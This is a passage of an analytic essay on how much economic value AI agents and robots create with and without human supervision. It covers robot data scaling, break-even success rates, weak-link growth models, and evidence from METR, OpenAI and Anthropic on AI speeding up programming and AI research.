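In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist announced that it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of real-world manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. The weakest assumption in this estimate is that the rate stays the same. If the rate doubled every year, it would take about 11 years.

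A huge budget could also shorten the wait from millennia to about a year. A hundred thousand years of recording is about 877 million hours, which 440,000 full-time operators could complete in a year. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $17.5 billion, not counting the cost of the robots.

However, an hour of data can be of little use. If the world's five million industrial robots recorded all their movements, they would produce 100,000 years of data in about a week, but most of it would show the same welds over and over. A general-purpose robot needs data from a variety of tasks, objects and places, which is harder to collect in bulk.

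Robots also may not need as much data as language models. An 18-year-old has been awake for about 12 years and can tie shoelaces, cook and wash up. The tasks themselves therefore don't require 100,000 years of experience, though a robot might need more than 12, because evolution gave people a head start and current models learn much less from each example than people do.

Robots can also learn from data recorded without robots, such as video of people. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg thinks recovering exact finger movements from it is extremely difficult. Figure's gains from training on human behavior suggest that household chores don't always require exact movements. Video may therefore supply much of the training data robots lack for handling towels and toys, but much less of what they need for buttons and keys.

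In a talk at MIT in November 2025, Goldberg said there is 100,000 times as much data for vision-language models as for robots. The ratio would be closer to 3,000 if measured against GEN-0's dataset. The Robot Report describes a more modest conclusion from Goldberg's work, that robots will not gain skills as quickly as chatbots did, and none of these objections refutes it.

### Does more data make robots better?

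Goldberg proposes putting robots to work on narrow jobs now and letting them collect data as they go. Engineers would use conventional methods, such as geometry and motion planning, to make the robots reliable enough to sell. Each job would then supply data for a similar one. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has collected 22 years of robot data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. That works out to about 520 packages per robot-hour, of which the robots drop a few, or less than 1%. The company has since moved on to stacking packages. Nobody yet knows whether a series of such steps would get robots from sorting packages to handling shirts.

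Generalist reported that training GEN-0 on more data reduced its error in predicting movements on later tasks. The error followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in data reduced it by the same proportion. If that proportion were 20%, going from 31 years of data to 100,000 would cut the error by a little over half. The improvement would be gradual, with no sudden jump at 100,000 years, and the number of dropped glasses would not necessarily fall by the same proportion as the prediction error.

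Data from real jobs has produced more practical gains. For example, Physical Intelligence reported that training on laundromat data halved how often the robots needed help, although the company was describing its own product and the robots could already fold laundry. There is much less evidence on whether more data of the same kind would teach a robot a task that depends on touch.

### Which limits come from having a body?

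Practice is slow for any agent, robot or software, that learns from the outside world. A software agent that runs a real shop has to wait for the seasons to change, just as a robot handling a towel has to wait to see what happens to it. Software agents can practice faster when they write code or prove theorems, because a computer can check the result at once.

Both kinds of agent also need many examples to learn what a person learns from a few. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". Both depend on a company to turn experience into better weights, and both need a reliable way to tell whether they succeeded. Robots sometimes have an advantage here, because a camera can usually show whether a towel is flat, while a software agent that has chosen a research project may not find out for a year whether it chose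 well.

Other limits come only from having a body. If a robot breaks a glass, someone has to sweep it up, whereas programmers can restore a software agent's files in seconds. A movement that suits a light arm may also fail on a heavy one, while software runs the same way on every suitable computer. And most robots have no sensors for much of what happens at their fingertips, but a log can record everything a software agent reads and does.

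A simulator that accurately modeled physical contact would remove many of these limits, because robots could then practice folding laundry about as cheaply as agents practice coding. But the robot's weights would still be frozen when it arrived at a customer's home, and someone would have to tell it details such as where the towels go.

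## How does a limit on autonomy become a limit on economic value?

An agent that fails at a third of its tasks may save one company most of its costs and be useless to another. Its value depends on how much a failure costs, who catches it and whether other work has to wait for a person. Across a whole economy, the agent's value also depends on how much of the remaining work only people can do.

### When is it worth giving a task to an agent?

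Suppose a task takes an accountant eight hours and costs $400. An agent can attempt it for $20. The accountant then spends two hours ($100) checking the result and does the whole task again if the agent has failed. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost is

$20 + $100 + (1 − *p*) × $400

This is less than $400 whenever *p* is above 30%, so an agent that fails two times in three is still worth using. The threshold is the combined cost of running the agent and checking its work, divided by the cost of having a person do the task. Since the agent is cheap, the threshold depends mostly on the cost of checking. If checking took six hours instead of two, the agent would have to succeed 80% of the time.

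Now suppose nobody checks, and a wrong result costs the company $4,000. The average cost is $20 + (1 − *p*) × $4,000, which is less than $400 only if *p* is above 90.5%.

| Agent's success rate | Person alone | Agent with a check | Agent without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $400 | $400 | $2,820 |
| 60% | $400 | $280 | $1,620 |
| 90% | $400 | $160 | $420 |
| 95% | $400 | $140 | $220 |
| 99% | $400 | $124 | $60 |

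At a 95% success rate, the unchecked agent costs less than the person but more than the checked agent. Dropping the check saves $100 per task but adds $3,600 to the cost of each failure, so it saves money only when the success rate is above 97.2%. At that rate, the checked agent already saves about $270 of the $380 that a perfect agent working alone would save.

An agent's success rate on a given task could take years to rise from 30% to 97.2%. On METR's type of curve, with the steepness of the earlier 12-hour example, the agent's time horizon would have to double about 9.5 times, which would take nearly three years at one doubling every 3.6 months. This estimate extends the curve well past the success rates METR can measure reliably. The wait could be longer on OpenAI's internal tasks, where the implied 80% horizon barely moved in seven months.

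The order reverses when mistakes are cheap. If a wrong result costs $500 instead of $4,000, an unchecked agent beats the person once its success rate reaches 24%, and paying for a check never helps. An agent that drafts advertising ideas, for example, can work alone even when most of its ideas are bad.

The threshold for supervised use also rises, from 30% to 75%, if the accountant misses one failure in five and each missed failure costs $4,000.

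Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, use a similar rule, except that the worker sends failed work back to the AI until it succeeds. If each attempt takes *t* of the worker's time to prompt and check and succeeds with probability *q*, the expected time is *t* / *q*. At $120 per attempt, the break-even success rate is again 30%, but above that rate, retrying is cheaper than having a person redo the work. At 60%, the average cost is $200 instead of $280. This calculation assumes that earlier failures don't change the chance of success, but an agent that fails a task tends to keep failing it.

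All of these rules cover only whether a person or an AI does a task, not who keeps a job. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models the same choice and separates four stages: a task's exposure to AI, a firm's adoption of AI, the reassignment of the task, and the change in employment.

### How automating one task changes the value of others

Making most products takes several tasks, and a failure in one can ruin the rest. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models it by multiplying the quality of each task to get the quality of the product. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, so when a machine takes over one, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

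Suppose a lawyer divides a day equally between reviewing documents and planning strategy, and that the quality of each is the fraction of the day spent on it. The case gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Now a machine reviews the documents with a quality of 0.4, which is worse than the lawyer's 0.5. The lawyer spends the whole day on strategy, and the case gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The firm gains by using a machine that is worse than the person it replaces. (Real quality does not keep rising in proportion to time, so the example exaggerates the gain.)

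Companies may also adopt automation in bundles when the gains from different tools multiply. If each of two tools raises the value of a $100 product by half, the first adds $50 and the second adds $75. At $60 per tool, neither is worth buying alone, but together they add $125 in value for $120. A company might ignore several years of improvements and then automate two tasks at once.

In this model, workers' income can rise even as machines take over some of their tasks, because each task they still do affects a more valuable product. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* applies this to the last tenth of a job, which may determine how good the service is. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task separately, overstate how many workers AI will displace. Their argument depends on people keeping some important tasks, so it doesn't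 apply to a worker whose last task an agent learns to do.

### Why a human step in the middle is expensive

Demirer and colleagues also consider the order of the steps. Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyzes it, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI could do the three middle steps in one run, which they call an AI chain, and the data scientist would check only the draft. A longer chain fails more often, because every step has to succeed, but it still needs only one check.

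The saving can be large enough that AI should do a step that people do better. Their example has three consecutive steps, with the numbers treated here as minutes.

| | Person does the step | Person prompts and checks one AI attempt | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Middle step | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Last step | 8 | 4 | 90% |

Taken separately, the person should do the first two steps and use AI only for the last, which costs 25 + 6 + 4 / 0.9 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three and the person checks only the end result, the expected cost is

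4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes

Keeping the six-minute step for a person adds about 20 minutes to the process, because breaking the chain means the person also has to do the first step or check it separately.

This result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that each attempt has a fresh chance of success, because the chain succeeds only 26% of the time and the worker needs about four attempts on average. The second is that a four-minute check at the end reveals any mistake, even though checking the first step directly would take 25 minutes. If the worker tried the chain once and went back to the old arrangement after a failure, the expected time would be about 30 minutes, and most of the saving would disappear.

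A less extreme example shows the effect of order alone. A process has two steps that are hard for AI and take a person six minutes each, and two that are easier for AI and take a person eight minutes each. If the hard and easy steps alternate, the fastest option is to use no AI, which takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are adjacent, AI can do both with a single check, and the process takes about 24 minutes. Both versions would score the same in a survey that counted how many steps AI can do.

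Demirer and colleagues found signs of this pattern in records of how people use Anthropic's models. Steps done by AI appear next to each other more often than chance would predict. Among similar steps, AI is more likely to do those whose neighboring steps it also does. Among processes with the same share of steps suited to AI, those where these steps are scattered use AI for less of the work. These are correlations, and a language model had to supply the order of the steps in one dataset, but the results held up in a second dataset where practitioners had documented the order themselves.

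The time an agent saves on the monthly financial report depends partly on where the accountant has to step in. If the agent needs help only with the final page to the owner, it can do everything before that in one run. If it needs a decision about refunds halfway through, the accountant has to open the file, work out what the agent has done and restart it. Writing down the refund rule in advance might save more time than a better model would.

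### From one company to the whole economy

For small changes, economists estimate the gain in productivity by multiplying the share of all costs that a technology affects by the average saving on those costs. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Daron Acemoglu applied this method to AI in 2024 and found that AI might raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got 0.7 points. Both estimates use the same method, so they differ because of disagreement about how many tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each.

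Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, give a worked example for 2030. Labor accounts for 60% of costs. AI affects 30% of that work, people use it in 40% of the cases where they could, and each use lowers costs by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 36%. The gain is

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3%. It makes no difference to this figure whether AI does the work alone or helps a person do it, as long as the saving is the same. A dollar saved under supervision raises productivity as much as a dollar saved without it.

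Autonomy can change the inputs to the rule. In the $400 task above, an agent with a 90% success rate saves 60% when a person checks its work, and a perfect agent working alone saves 95%. If AI did 12% of all work, as in the example for 2030, the rule would give a productivity gain of about 4% with the checked agent and 7% with the perfect one. Greater autonomy might also make AI worth using for more tasks, which would widen the gap.

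### How weak links limit the gain

The rule breaks down when some tasks become extremely cheap, because they stop being a large share of costs. Farming once accounted for most economic output. Machines made it far more productive, and it is now 1% to 2% of US output, so another large improvement would add little.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily the economy can replace one task with another. If σ is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, its use rises by about 5% relative to the other. When σ is below 1, the tasks that stay expensive take up a growing share of spending and limit total output.

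Suppose that tasks making up a share *s* of all costs become free. If the workers and equipment they used can move to the remaining tasks, output rises to at most

(1 − *s*)^(−1 / (1 − σ))

times its old level. The simplest case is σ near zero, when the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. If half of all costs disappear, the same workers and equipment can do twice as much of the other half, so output doubles. With a higher σ, companies can also use the free tasks in place of some of the expensive ones.

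Jones and Tonetti use a stricter version in which nobody moves. The exponent is then −σ / (1 − σ), and the gain is smaller by a factor of 1 / (1 − *s*). The table shows both versions when half of all costs disappear.

| σ | Output if workers and equipment stay put | Output if they move |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Unchanged | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times |

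The limit disappears as σ approaches 1, and the value of σ can matter more than decades of progress in AI. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, but note that estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive software would raise US output by only about 2% at σ = 0.5, because software makes up about 2% of GDP. Infinite productivity in a third of the economy's work would raise output by 18% at σ = 0.3. But if the people who used to do that work moved to the other two-thirds and worked just as well there, the gain would be about 78%.

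In practice, such moves are slow. A software engineer may find it hard to become an electrician. Korinek and colleagues report that between 2010 and 2019, only 19% of unemployed US workers from management, professional, sales and office jobs who found work found it outside those fields. Far more would presumably switch if electricians' wages rose sharply, but retraining takes years.

The formula also assumes that the automated tasks cost nothing, including for computing, and that people get no better at the rest. It leaves out new inventions and growth in the total amount of equipment, either of which could push output above the limit. The formula gives a one-time rise in the level of output. Whether growth stays higher afterwards depends on whether AI keeps taking over new tasks.

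### What could software agents add without robots?

To apply the formula, we need to know how much work people do on computers. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated during the pandemic that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* instead used GPT-4o to classify individual tasks and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. The five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. Most jobs that include computer work therefore also include something that a software agent cannot do.

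*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US work hours, 44% through agents and the remaining 13% through robots, according to Ozimek (2025) in *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours*. The McKinsey Global Institute, which published the estimate, warns that it is not a forecast of job losses, and it assumes that companies redesign their work around the technology. Epoch AI got a less favorable result when it tested agents on its own office work, where none met the standard for an employee.

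The table shows the most that output could rise if all of this work became free, assuming σ is 0.5. It multiplies each share by 0.6 because labor makes up about 60% of all costs. This adjustment is rough, since tasks and hours don't all pay the same.

| Work that software agents take over | Share of all work | Output if workers stay put | Output if they move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote tasks (Epoch AI) | 34% of tasks | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
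| Hours agents could automate (Yee and colleagues) | 44% of hours | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| Jobs people can do from home (Dingel and Neiman) | 46% of wages | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| All cognitive occupations (Korinek and colleagues) | 62% of employment | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |

Even without robots, fully autonomous software agents could greatly increase output. Doubling output over ten years would mean growth of about 7% a year, more than three times the usual US rate. If companies also added equipment and buildings as fast as output grew, automating the jobs people can do from home could multiply output by at most about 3.4, instead of 1.9.

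Robots would add more to output than their share of work hours suggests. Using the estimates by Yee and colleagues, and assuming that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, automating the 44% of work hours that agents could cover would raise output to about 1.8 times its current level. Also automating the 13% that robots could cover would raise it to 2.3 times. The robots' share of hours is less than a third of the agents' share, but automating it adds more than half as much output because it removes some of the remaining weak links.

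Korinek and colleagues model a more gradual version, in which AI takes over cognitive work and robots don't improve quickly. By 2030, GDP is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than without AI, depending on the scenario. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Wages end up 11.5% lower in cognitive jobs than without AI, and 34% higher in all other jobs. This is what one would expect if physical and face-to-face work had become what limits output.

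Their model also gives a rough estimate of what autonomy adds. In the middle scenario, AI does the work outright in three-quarters of its uses and helps a person in the rest. If it only ever helped a person but saved just as much each time, their approximate equations would give a GDP gain of about 5% instead of 9%. (The exact solution for the scenario is the 8.3% above.) Most of the difference arises because companies invest in more equipment when machines do the work. So in this model, over half of the gain would arrive without autonomy, though the comparison leaves out the larger savings that autonomy might bring.

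### Could computer work replace physical work?

Epoch AI expects much larger gains, because it thinks σ is probably well above 1. In its pessimistic case, σ is 0.5, half of the displaced workers move to other tasks, and GDP roughly doubles. In its optimistic case, σ is 10, and a hundredfold to thousandfold increase in remote work raises GDP more than tenfold.

Epoch AI's main evidence comes from the pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between late 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall may have come from people who stopped working. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that remote tasks can easily replace in-person ones. It also points to a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers can replace each other, where higher values mean easier replacement. Most estimates were between 1 and 3, and the true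 value may be closer to 4 after correcting for publication bias.

But the pandemic mostly changed where people did their tasks. Accountants still closed the books, but from home, while farmers and nurses kept going to work. Epoch AI acknowledges that many office tasks may have been possible to do remotely all along, and replies that AI could then automate even more of the economy. That reply supports a large gain but not a σ of 10, and the gain is limited unless σ is high.

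A σ measured under ordinary conditions may also be a poor guide to an economy with a thousand times as much computer work. A shop can replace some of its sales staff with a website, but it still needs someone to make and deliver the goods. If σ were 10 everywhere, then by Epoch AI's formula an economy with no physical work could still produce about 30% of today's output, and a hundred times as much computer work would raise that to 30 times today's output. Such an economy would have no food or housing, so the pessimistic case is the better guide to what software could do alone, though Epoch AI is right that people would find many substitutes that they don't bother with today.

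Epoch AI's case is stronger if advances in robotics follow. Epoch AI also expects AI to speed up research, which could raise growth further, but the essay's calculation does not include this effect. In Epoch AI's larger model, *GATE* (2025), investment in computing drives automation, which increases growth and pays for more investment.

### What happens as fewer tasks need people?

Weak links may explain why computers have not already transformed growth. Charles Jones points out in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. But people are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix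 to invert.

Jones and Tonetti find that most past growth came from giving machines more tasks. They estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. This suggests that an agent adds more by learning to do something new than by getting ever better at coding. The figure is uncertain because they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks companies had automated. It also falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3.

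They then project two futures. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (No real economy could reach infinite income. The result means that growth keeps speeding up until the model no longer applies.)

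In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement mainly to how seriously each side takes weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because he expects automation to come sooner than even the faster projection. Recent progress in software agents gives this view some support, but progress in robotics gives it much less, and physical tasks are the most likely weak links once software agents can do most computer work.

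In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies the opposite extreme, in which AI can do every kind of work, including physical work, given enough computing power. He divides work into bottlenecks, which have to expand for the economy to keep growing, and accessory work, which does not. Producing energy and delivering goods are likely bottlenecks, while fine dining and live performance may be accessory. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, because expanding everything else would make no sense while an essential task stayed fixed.

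Restrepo assumes that the last weak links disappear. Output then grows as fast as computing power. People can still work, but their wages can't rise above the cost of the computing needed to replace them, and their share of total income falls towards zero. This result does not contradict Jones and Tonetti's, since they ask how long the weak links might take to disappear and Restrepo gives no date.

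Removing nearly all of the weak links could also be worth a great deal. If the tasks that make up 95% of costs became free and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.3, output would rise 3.6 times if workers kept their current tasks and about 72 times if they all moved to the remaining ones. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people got better at those remaining tasks, such as running a kindergarten classroom or calming a patient with dementia at night.

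It could take a long time to find out whether some tasks will never be automated. In Jones and Tonetti's slower projection, an economy that eventually automates every task and one that never automates the last 3% grow at almost the same rate for the next 75 years. In the faster projection, their growth rates diverge before 2060.

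## How much value does AI create under human supervision?

In the economic models, a dollar that AI saves under human supervision counts as much as a dollar it saves working alone. The strong version of the claim about autonomy, that AI creates little value without it, is therefore true only if AI saves little under supervision.

### What customers pay for AI

OpenAI's revenue almost tripled from a year earlier to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and has no plan to sell ads (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026).

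Annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, is less reliable. In September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's figure at nearly $70 billion. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that it is now about $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it stayed flat from the end of September to the end of November.

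More than half of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue came from businesses, and Blake attributes this partly to coding agents. Business spending doubled from the previous quarter, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). Since total revenue rose by nearly half, businesses must have accounted for about three-quarters of the growth.

The split between businesses and consumers only roughly matches the split between agents and chat, because companies also buy chat subscriptions and individuals also pay for coding agents. Agents can bring in a large share of revenue even if most people only chat. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). One day of that use would pay for 120 monthly chat subscriptions at $20 each.

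People still direct and check much of what agents do, so not all revenue from agents can be attributed to autonomy. Customers pay tens of billions of dollars a year for AI that often needs supervision. Unless they are overestimating what they get, this is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the claim that AI's economic value depends on autonomy.

Some companies may be paying more for AI than it is worth to them, since a company that is trying out a tool may not know yet whether it saves money. But Todd (2026) argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI's price is more likely to be below its value than above it, because competition from open models keeps prices down. In the invented example of the monthly financial report, the customer paid $20 for AI that saved $600 of labor.

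AI's net value also depends on how much it costs to supply. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, so it spent about $21 billion. If all of that money had gone on serving customers, they would have needed more than $2 of benefit for every dollar they paid before AI created any net value. Some of it went on developing future models, so the benefit required is lower.

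Anthropic's net loss makes its business look much worse than it is. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the loss to a rise in the value of the company's shares, which forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors. The company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half.

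Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about 25 years of revenue at the first-half rate. The company is clearly betting on far more value than its customers pay for today, but that is little evidence of whether today's supervised use is worthwhile.

### How much do people leave to AI?

AI did only part of the work in most tasks that workers described in Epoch AI's July 2026 survey. Among people who design software or computer systems, 57% used AI for that work, but only 10% left all or nearly all of it to AI. For each of the other nine tasks, fewer than 7% did so. AI use was lowest for maintaining records, at 25%.

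Workers used 6% of AI outputs unchanged and another 60% with only minor edits. They heavily reworked or mostly redid just 5%. That share should be much higher if repairs usually took as much time as AI saved, as the strong version suggests.

However, people can spend a long time checking AI output even if they change little. An accountant might spend an hour reading an AI-drafted report and correct one number, or spend a minute on it and miss the error. Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between how much people edited the output and whether they saved time.

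Supervision can also rescue work that would otherwise fail. OpenAI looked at research tasks its agents had completed successfully over about six months, focusing on those that would take a person four to eight hours. More than half involved at least one human intervention, according to *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026). If those tasks would have failed without intervention, supervision at least doubled the number of tasks of this length that agents finished.

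Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one case, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The exact share is uncertain because the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, but measurement error is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

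### Does AI make programmers faster?

People may buy AI and feel that it helps without getting more done. METR tested this in a randomized trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

That result was good evidence for the strong version at the time, but it describes tools that are now well out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these results:

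| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Roughly pooling the two groups in the second trial gives a time saving of about 6%, with an interval that still includes zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concluded that the newer models probably produced "material acceleration". That conclusion depends less on the measured times than on the work that developers kept out of the trial.

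*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some declined to take part in the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

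Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer withholds the tenth, AI seems to make no difference.

METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off. A preference for AI doesn't prove that it saves time, because METR's first trial showed that developers' estimates of their own speedup can be unreliable. Developers may prefer AI because it makes work more pleasant, which is a benefit but doesn't raise output.

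METR used a different design in a pilot reported in November 2026. It gave all participants the same task, speeding up a script for fine-tuning a model, so nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

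People in both groups worked with AI, so the pilot shows how much a better model can add while a person stays involved, not how much AI adds compared with no AI. Fable 5 can do more on its own than Opus 4.6, so some of the gain may have come from greater autonomy within the eight hours.

A ratio of working times can also exaggerate a small difference in results. Suppose people using the older model cut the script's running time to 32 minutes after 4.4 hours of work, and to 30 minutes after eight. If people using a newer model reached 30 minutes after 4.4 hours, they would count as working 1.8 times faster, although their script would run only two minutes faster than the one produced with the older model in the same time. The gain might also be smaller on tasks where success is harder to measure than a script's running time.

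Workers report gains of a similar size. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, though METR saw reasons to doubt that the gain was so large. Such gains are hard to measure partly because AI changes which tasks people do, so METR distinguishes between gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in value.

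Suppose a programmer who earns $50 an hour would need 20 hours, or $1,000 of paid time, to build a sales dashboard without AI. The dashboard is worth $150 to the company, so nobody asks for one. With AI it takes two hours and costs $100, so the programmer now makes two a week. AI has made this task ten times faster, but the programmer gives up four hours of other work, worth $200, to produce dashboards worth $300. The gain is $100 a week on work worth $2,000, or 5%.

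### How much has AI sped up AI research?

AI companies use their own agents more heavily than almost anyone else. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. In *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) described this as more than three days of "research output" for each day of human work, but the figure measures how long the agents ran.

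Popular AI describes, for example, a researcher who works for eight hours while four agents run for about 25 hours in total. The ratio of agent hours to researcher hours is 3.1 whether the agents produce several useful experiments or spend most of the day retrying failed ones. By October, average use had risen to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers typically had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak.

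OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments, but they had more computing power to run them. OpenAI expected research to speed up by less than activity had increased, because many other things can hold research back. Some of the extra activity also creates extra checking work. In October, OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

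A better clue to the agents' value is what researchers would give up to keep them. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would trade for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If a team's output is proportional to its size, agents would have to make the remaining 60% at least 1.67 times as productive for the team to produce as much as before. The answers were hypothetical and came from employees of the company that makes the agents, and some of the same researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment.

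Even a real gain of that size would not justify the same spending on every worker. To pay for themselves, agents that cost $2,400 a day at list prices would have to raise the output of a researcher who costs $4,000 a day by 60%, but make an accountant who costs $400 a day seven times as productive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI run up bills of up to $23,000 a day.

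Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the increase still implies that researchers have become more than twice as productive.

The model in METR (2026) divides a researcher's time between coding and everything else. In its simplest case, people keep the same division of time as coding gets faster, and the gain in output from eight times as much code is

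8^β

where β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If coding took a fifth of the time, output rises 1.5 times. If it took a third, output doubles, and if it took half, output rises 2.8 times. So Kwa's conclusion holds in this case if coding used to take more than a third of researchers' time.

The calculation assumes that each new line of code is as useful as an old one. METR found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed a well-known coding benchmark's automatic tests. Anthropic's engineers review their agents' code, so they may filter out most such changes. But if the extra code made the total output of code only four times as valuable as before, the gain at a one-third share would fall from 2 times to 1.6 times.

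METR has also tried to measure research results directly. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, it studied Anthropic's internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Rundown AI reports. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

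On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, fitting a year of progress into seven months. This is some of the best evidence against the strong version, because people still supervised the work and Claude led only about a quarter of it. But the share Claude led was rising quickly over the same months, so the evidence does not show that autonomy is unimportant.

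The estimate is also uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. There was no comparison group without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

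AI research may be an unusually favorable case, because its researchers have three advantages that an accounting firm lacks. They know the models well, can run as many agents as they like and often get a clear score at the end.

### Why don't the gains show up in profits and productivity statistics?

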